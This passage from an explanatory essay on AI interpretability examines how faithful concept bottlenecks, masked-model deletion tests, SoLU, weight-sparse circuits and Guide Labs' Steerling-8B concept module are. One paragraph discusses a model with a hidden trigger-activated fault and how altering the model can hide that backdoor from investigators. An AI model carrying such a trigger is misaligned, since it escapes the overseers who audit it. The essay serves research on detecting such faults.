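With eight concepts, the altered model had an AUROC of 0.947 for telling malignant from benign lesions, compared with 0.963 for the original. On photographs from 100 categories, however, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, presumably because the 170 concepts couldn't distinguish similar categories. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 68.0% by adding a second classifier that uses the activations directly. This classifier mainly changes answers that would have been wrong based on the concepts alone, and the concepts do not explain those changed answers.

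The method takes little work because the network itself needs no retraining and the concept images can come from another dataset. On a collection of bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck, which learns its concepts during training, needed 20 times as many annotations to perform about as well. But ordinary bottlenecks may represent their concepts better. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a bottleneck's concept values and the true ones, compared with 0.72 for values that linear probes read from an ordinary network.

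The concept weights describe the new classifier, which learned from the correct labels rather than the original classifier's outputs, so the two may disagree. The weights explain the last step of a hospital's model only if the hospital switches to the new classifier. If it keeps the original, they explain a different model, which is what Rudin objected to in ProPublica's account of COMPAS.

Even for the new classifier, the names of the concepts may be wrong. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and we invent two scores, $p = 2a + b$ and $q = a - b$, and label them "yellow belly" and "black crown". A linear classifier can recover the activation exactly from these scores, since $a = (p+q)/3$ and $b = (p-2q)/3$. It will therefore be as accurate as one that uses $a$ and $b$ directly, although the labels mean nothing. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck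 Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that on standard image collections, classifiers using random directions came close to the accuracy of those using the same number of real concepts.

Another test used artificial images whose shapes, colours and textures were known, with concept directions learned from images of a different kind. A classifier trained on the resulting scores was right every time. When it was replaced with one that applied the correct rule, for example that a red striped square must score highly on "red", "striped" and "square", accuracy was only 21%, so the scores did not mean what their names suggested. When another AI model supplied the concept labels, accuracy with the correct rule was as low as 4%, close to the 3% expected from guessing. Randomly changing a quarter of the correct labels did little harm, because random errors cancel out, whereas consistent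 errors, such as labelling all water as "boat", do not.

Few real datasets have the concept labels that this check needs. But Schmalwasser and colleagues found that when the concept images come from another source, a simpler check gives a good warning of poor concept scores. The more easily a classifier could tell the concept images from the task's images, the worse the concept scores were on the task.

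### Making removal tests fair

Researchers can also leave a model's structure alone and train it on texts with missing words, so that deletion becomes a fair test of an explanation. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Training for such models normally hides about 15% of the words, while a deletion test may hide all of them. When fine-tuning RoBERTa for a task, they left half the texts in each batch intact and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the rest.

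Performance on intact texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets. With every word hidden, the new models did about as well as always giving the most common answer, while ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse. In a statistical test, partly hidden texts consistently produced normal activations only in the new models. Fine-tuning the new models took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two artificial datasets, the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly.

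To test an explanation, the researchers hid the highest-scoring words, perhaps a tenth of the text at a time, and recalculated the scores after each round until no words were left. If the explanation is faithful, hiding these words should damage the model's performance faster than hiding random ones. Recalculating helps when either of two words would be enough for the model's prediction. In the spam filter, hiding one suspicious word raises the other's score from 0 to 1.

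On this test, where 0 means no better than random, scores from hiding one word at a time got 51.6% on film reviews and integrated gradients got 31.8%. Gradients multiplied by the input got −3.7%, slightly worse than random. Searching for the order of words that did the most damage got the best result, 56.4%, but that search optimises the test itself, so its high score mostly shows that the search worked. In their paper on the two paradigms, Madsen and colleagues warn that people developing new approaches may again take faithfulness for granted. A single test that methods can optimise directly carries this risk.

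An older solution was to delete the words an explanation marked as important and retrain the model, but this meant testing a different model from the one in use. Madsen and colleagues require the two to be the same. A developer has to fine-tune RoBERTa for the task anyway, so they can use the researchers' training method and deploy the same version they test. The results don't carry over to an ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa. The test isn't valid for that version, so the researchers couldn't measure whether their training had made explanations more faithful. Models such as GPT, which write one word after another, would first have to learn to handle hidden words.

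### When the original is the one under investigation

A developer who deploys an altered model needs an explanation of that model, and any difference from the original matters only for performance and safety testing. Someone investigating a model already in use has a harder problem, because altering the model may change the fault they are looking for. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger never appears in the text used for further training, limiting the loss or penalising changes in the model's probabilities does not ensure that the behaviour is preserved. The altered model might lose the fault or produce it through a different mechanism, so finding no fault in the altered model would be weak evidence about the original.

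Researchers can still use the altered model to form hypotheses and test them on the original. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing a proposed circuit with that of removing the same number of random parts, and checking that unrelated behaviours remain intact. The sparse GPT-2 suits this test because it has the same 144 heads as the original. Researchers could disable the nine copying heads in the original and see whether this impairs copying more than disabling nine random heads does. Even if it did, the nine heads could not fully explain copying in the original, which needed 61 heads to reach the same 90%.

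## Does building interpretability in from the start avoid these limits?

When developers design a model to be readable before training it, the explanation describes the model people will use, so there is no separate original that it might fail to match. The explanation could still be wrong or leave much out, and the constraints that make the model readable could make it perform worse.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

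A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those concepts. It learns from examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer, and the loss penalises mistakes in either. A bird classifier of this kind might score "yellow belly" and "black crown" from 0 to 1, then choose the species from a weighted sum of the two scores.

A value between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or a no. If two species both have a yellow belly and a black crown, the concepts cannot distinguish them, but the network could still give "yellow belly" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.98 for the other. Both values mean yes, so the penalty for concept errors stays small, and the last step can identify the species by checking whether the value is above 0.94. This problem, called leakage, also affects Guide Labs' hypothetical "sports" variable, which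 carried information about gender as well.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe an earlier remedy, which trains the last step on the true concept labels instead of the network's predictions. The last step receives only 1s and 0s, so it cannot learn to use the decimals. But it also cannot distinguish the two species, so preventing leakage reduces accuracy whenever the named concepts are not enough for the task. Designers can recover the accuracy by adding unnamed variables, but nobody can interpret those variables in advance.

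### Readable neurons and hidden features

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make neurons readable by changing the function that determines how strongly they respond. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a competition with the other neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

With four neurons, the function turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The two input vectors have the same length, but the output is nearly four times as strong when the signal is on a single neuron as when it is spread over all four. The function therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

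In blind comparisons, people could suggest a meaning for more of the neurons in SoLU models than in ordinary ones, and the SoLU models predicted text about as well. But to keep that performance, the researchers had to add a step that rescales the layer's values after the neurons compete. Rescaling can make a faint pattern strong again when no neuron is very active. They found signs that the networks used this step to pass on other features as small values spread over many neurons, which would make those features harder to read than before.

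Gao and colleagues at OpenAI list the SoLU experiment among earlier attempts to build interpretable models. A higher share of readable neurons, as in SoLU, does not mean people understand more of the model, because the share does not count features that have moved elsewhere. The evidence for hidden features was only suggestive, though, and the researchers who ran the experiment still considered SoLU an improvement.

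### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues constrained the connections instead, in weight-sparse models they presented in November 2025. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the algorithm gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A milder constraint leaves about one in four activations nonzero.

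The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron and every channel, including those inside attention heads, an on-off switch. They then searched for the smallest set of parts that could stay on while keeping the average loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each switched-off part at its average value over the training text.

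On average, the resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the parts in a circuit severely impaired the model's performance on the task.

The clearest circuit closes a string of text. Python allows a string to begin with a single or a double quotation mark, but it must end with the same kind. The model does this in two steps:

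1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP become active. One responds to either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for positions where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

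The head finds the opening mark by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each earlier position. In this circuit, the query is constant and the key comes from the first neuron. In a made-up example where the match scores 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions, the opening mark receives $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or about 94%, of the attention. The head then copies mostly that mark's type.

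The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Its two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections in the whole network, so Gao and colleagues hope that someone could find such a circuit by following the weights, without first choosing a task. This looks harder for their other two examples, where the main channels that track how deeply lists are nested have 283 connections and those that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100. The researchers chose all three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

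Besides the errors on very long lists, the nesting circuit was used to predict another mistake in the full model. The circuit counts opening brackets, so an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list should make it overestimate the nesting depth. Adding such a comment did make the model close a flat list as if it were nested. This is better evidence than the circuit's size that the circuit explains the full model, since nobody had pruned the model to make this mistake.

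### What pruning can create

A small circuit may perform a task differently from the full model. In February 2026, a researcher who had trained weight-sparse models on simple stories tested for this and repeated the main comparison of circuit sizes. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower.

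The researcher then invented a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. A circuit of about 30 parts was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of outputting "he" or "she" needed about 10 parts. Nobody had trained the model to follow the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created that behaviour.

Removing parts can do this because the contributions of a network's parts often cancel. For example, one part might add 3 to the score for "is" after a man's name, and another might subtract 3. The full model then has no tendency to write "is", but a circuit without the second part does. The search keeps this circuit because it minimizes loss on the task without measuring whether the circuit agrees with the model.

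Other tests found differences between pruned circuits and the original model on sensible tasks. The original model chose a pronoun using an attention head that attended to the earlier name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended to every word equally, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels were nearly inactive except on names. Some parts also changed meaning. One distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

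The most direct test was whether circuits behave like the model on new kinds of sentences. In "when Leo was at the shop, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". A model could choose the pronoun that fits the first name, or the opposite of the one that fits the second. The two rules give the same answers when one person is male and the other female, and the researcher used only such sentences for pruning. When both people had the same gender, the full model chose correctly 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss were wrong nearly every time on these sentences. Repeating the search from different random starting points could therefore produce circuits with opposite behaviour, even though the model had been designed to be readable.

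These results do not refute the string-closing circuit. The replication used different text and tasks, and it usually set the removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI replaced them with averages. Setting them to zero gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that using averages would have given larger, more faithful ones, with about 100 parts for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues had also checked their descriptions by changing activations, and had conceded that replacing parts with averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

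A network's own rescaling step can also make a circuit look better than it is. Removing most of the network's parts shrinks the residual stream, and the last rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. When the researcher fixed the amount of rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to be much larger. Fixing it also made the circuits behave more like the full model on same-gender sentences in a larger network, but less like it in a smaller one.

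One proposed remedy is to remove randomly or adversarially chosen parts of the model outside the circuit, rather than everything outside it at once, and require the circuit's behaviour to survive. This would make it harder for a circuit to depend on one convenient combination of removals. It is not yet known whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under this stricter test.

The replication targeted the pruning method, not the training. Evidence about single weights avoids the problem with pruning, because each weight is part of the model whether or not anyone prunes it. The comparison in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* therefore suggests that sparse training does make the network itself more readable, although even among the important weights, most still lack a description.

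Sparse models need so much more computing power that Gao and colleagues expect them never to match the most capable models. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even their small models still had neurons with several meanings.

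### Steerling's concepts

Guide Labs puts the constraint at the end of the network, where the penalty is much smaller. Steerling-8B, which the company described in August 2026, has about 8 billion weights. It was trained to fill in hidden words and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. A concept module between the last layer and the output accounts for about 4% of the weights.

The last layer produces a list of numbers, $h$, for each token. The module uses it to give every concept a value between 0 and 1, and each concept also has a learned direction. Adding up the directions in proportion to the values gives $\hat{k}$ for the 33,732 concepts with labels and $\hat{u}$ for another 101,196 without. Whatever remains is the residual:

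$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The score of a possible output token $y$ is then a sum of three contributions, where $W_y$ is the list of weights for that token:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y.$$

In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active for a token, so each score is the sum of at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual.

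The labels come from other language models. One model tagged 44 million short passages, and Guide Labs grouped the tags into concepts. A second model learned to assign the concepts to passages and labelled the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. In a test of the names, people saw words typical of a concept's passages and rated several possible names from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The names therefore fit the labelled text, but the test did not involve Steerling's own variables.

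For those, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its direction makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5 before the model being tested learned to follow instructions and 3.81 afterwards. The ratings are evidence about how the concepts affect the output, but not about leakage, because a concept's value could carry extra information while its direction still promotes the right words.

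Their attempts to prevent leakage show how easily the names can lose their meaning. For part of the training, the module received the true labels in place of its own predictions. In a smaller model, the researchers compared keeping this substitution half of the time with phasing it out. Language ability was the same in both cases, but the rating for names reached 3.7 with the substitution kept and stalled at about 2.6 with it phased out. This supports Guide Labs' argument that training a network for prediction alone does nothing to keep its variables readable. Steerling's own substitution ended in the last phase of its main training, when removing it no longer lowered the rating.

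Another loss term discourages the unlabelled concepts from repeating what the labelled ones encode, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if the labelled part is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the unlabelled part is its square, their covariance is zero although the first completely determines the second. The linear measure also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 (lower is better) when Steerling was trained to follow instructions.

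### An exact sum and a useful one

The sum for $\ell_y$ is exact, but this doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to $h$ either way.

For example, let $h = (5, 3)$ and $W_y = (1, 1)$, so that the score is 8. If the labelled concepts supply $(3, 1)$ and the unlabelled ones $(1, 2)$, the residual is $(1, 0)$ and the contributions are 4, 3 and 1. If we replace the labelled part with arbitrary numbers, such as $(-2, 7)$, the residual becomes $(6, -6)$ and the contributions become 5, 3 and 0, which still add up to 8. The model would write the same text, but its explanation would be worthless.

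So the concepts are not a strict bottleneck, because the residual lets everything in $h$ through. Someone who removes a concept has to hold the residual fixed, or it will compensate for the change. With the residual fixed, the score changes by exactly the concept's contribution, and Guide Labs' condition of agreement holds. Training makes the model use the concepts by comparing them with labels and randomly switching off parts of the residual, so that the model cannot depend on the residual too heavily.

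Guide Labs also tried training a smaller model with no residual, so that every output had to pass through the concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers to each question, was about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing. Madsen and colleagues considered this loss of accuracy too large and kept the residual in Steerling.

To measure how much the concepts explain, they compare the sizes of the three contributions, ignoring their signs:

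$$\text{concept share} = \frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

The average share was 87.6% before Steerling was trained to follow instructions and 89.3% afterwards, which leaves 12.4% and 10.7% in the residual. The share counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it can be high even when labelled concepts contribute little. If labelled concepts contribute 1, unlabelled concepts 8 and the residual 1, the share is 90%, but labelled concepts supplied only a tenth of the score. The share also ignores signs, so contributions of 5, −4 and 1 give 90% too, although the total is 2 and the residual supplied half of it.

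Someone would have to study an unlabelled concept after training to learn what it represents, just as they would study a latent in a sparse autoencoder. They would also have to study the 32 layers that compute $h$, because the sum doesn't explain those layers.

### Changing concepts and hiding words

If each concept has its own direction, adding more of that direction should make the model write about the concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts near the end of the first phase of training and used a language model to score the results. The table gives two average scores, each from 0 to 2, and their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

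| Method | Concept present | Quality of the text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Adding the direction made the concept more noticeable, but it damaged the text so much that asking the model for the concept worked better overall. Roughly a third of the concepts did not become active however strong the intervention was, a problem that Madsen and colleagues associate with less common concepts. The exact sum describes only the last step, but the intervention changes earlier layers, and the model's training had not included such changes. Guide Labs then added training in which the model had to respond to them. The combined score rose to 1.15, close to the score for asking with the earlier version.

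The direction for academic and commercial publishing also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" less likely, which its name did not convey. Subtracting the direction to suppress the concept therefore made those words more likely. The researchers solved this by subtracting only the effects on words that the concept promotes.

Steerling also scores the words of its input. Deletion is a fair test for this model because it was trained on text with hidden words, but the scores that Guide Labs displays come from integrated gradients, with the mask for a hidden word as the reference input. This method follows a straight line from the mask to the word, which passes through mixtures of the two. The model's training text contained masks and words but no such mixtures, although Madsen and colleagues describe them as states the model trained on. Using the mask also does not remove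 the limit that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients.

Steerling can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output, but Guide Labs does not claim that these passages caused the output.

### What the constraints cost Steerling

Guide Labs says Steerling comes within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table gives average scores, in per cent, from Madsen and colleagues. The scores for the base models cover seven tests, and those for the instruction-following versions cover six, some of which are different.

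| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, and Steerling scores about 11% lower, which roughly supports the claim. But it does better than the two weakest models and much worse than the strongest. The gap is wider for the instruction versions, where the other five average 45.4 and Steerling scores about 26% lower. It does especially badly on mathematics and on tests of broad knowledge.

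This does not show that readability caused the gap. The other models had different data and more computing power, and their scores come from several reports. Some of Steerling's problems had causes other than readability. For instance, its first training text contained little mathematics or code, and a schedule that hid too many words lowered its score on a test of knowledge. Guide Labs corrected both in a second phase of training.

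The better evidence on how much the concept module reduces performance comes from smaller models that the company trained with and without it, on the same data and over a thousandfold range of computing power. The company tested ordinary models that write from left to right as well as models like Steerling, and concluded that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The module's share of the weights does shrink quickly, from about 89% in a model with 10 million weights to 4% in Steerling, because the number of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows.

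That shrinking share also makes the trend hard to interpret. The fitted curves imply that models with the module improve faster as computing power increases, but Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, where the concepts take up most of the weights. Their best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The module plausibly reduces performance only slightly at this size, but the experiments are weaker evidence about models trained with thousands of times more computing power.

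The four measures of interpretability, including the rating for names and the concept share, also improved with scale in the smaller models. If this continues, larger models would be easier to explain in the ways that Guide Labs measures. But those measures concern the concept module, and a larger model has more layers before it. The measures could all improve while the computation that produces $h$ becomes harder to follow.

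All these results for Steerling come from Guide Labs, which has released the model, so others can run the kind of test that exposed the problems with pruned circuits. They could switch off the residual in the finished model and measure how much worse it predicts text, or report the labelled concepts' share separately. They could also check for leakage by training a probe to read, from a concept's value, properties that the concept's name does not mention, then changing the value to see whether the output depends on those properties.
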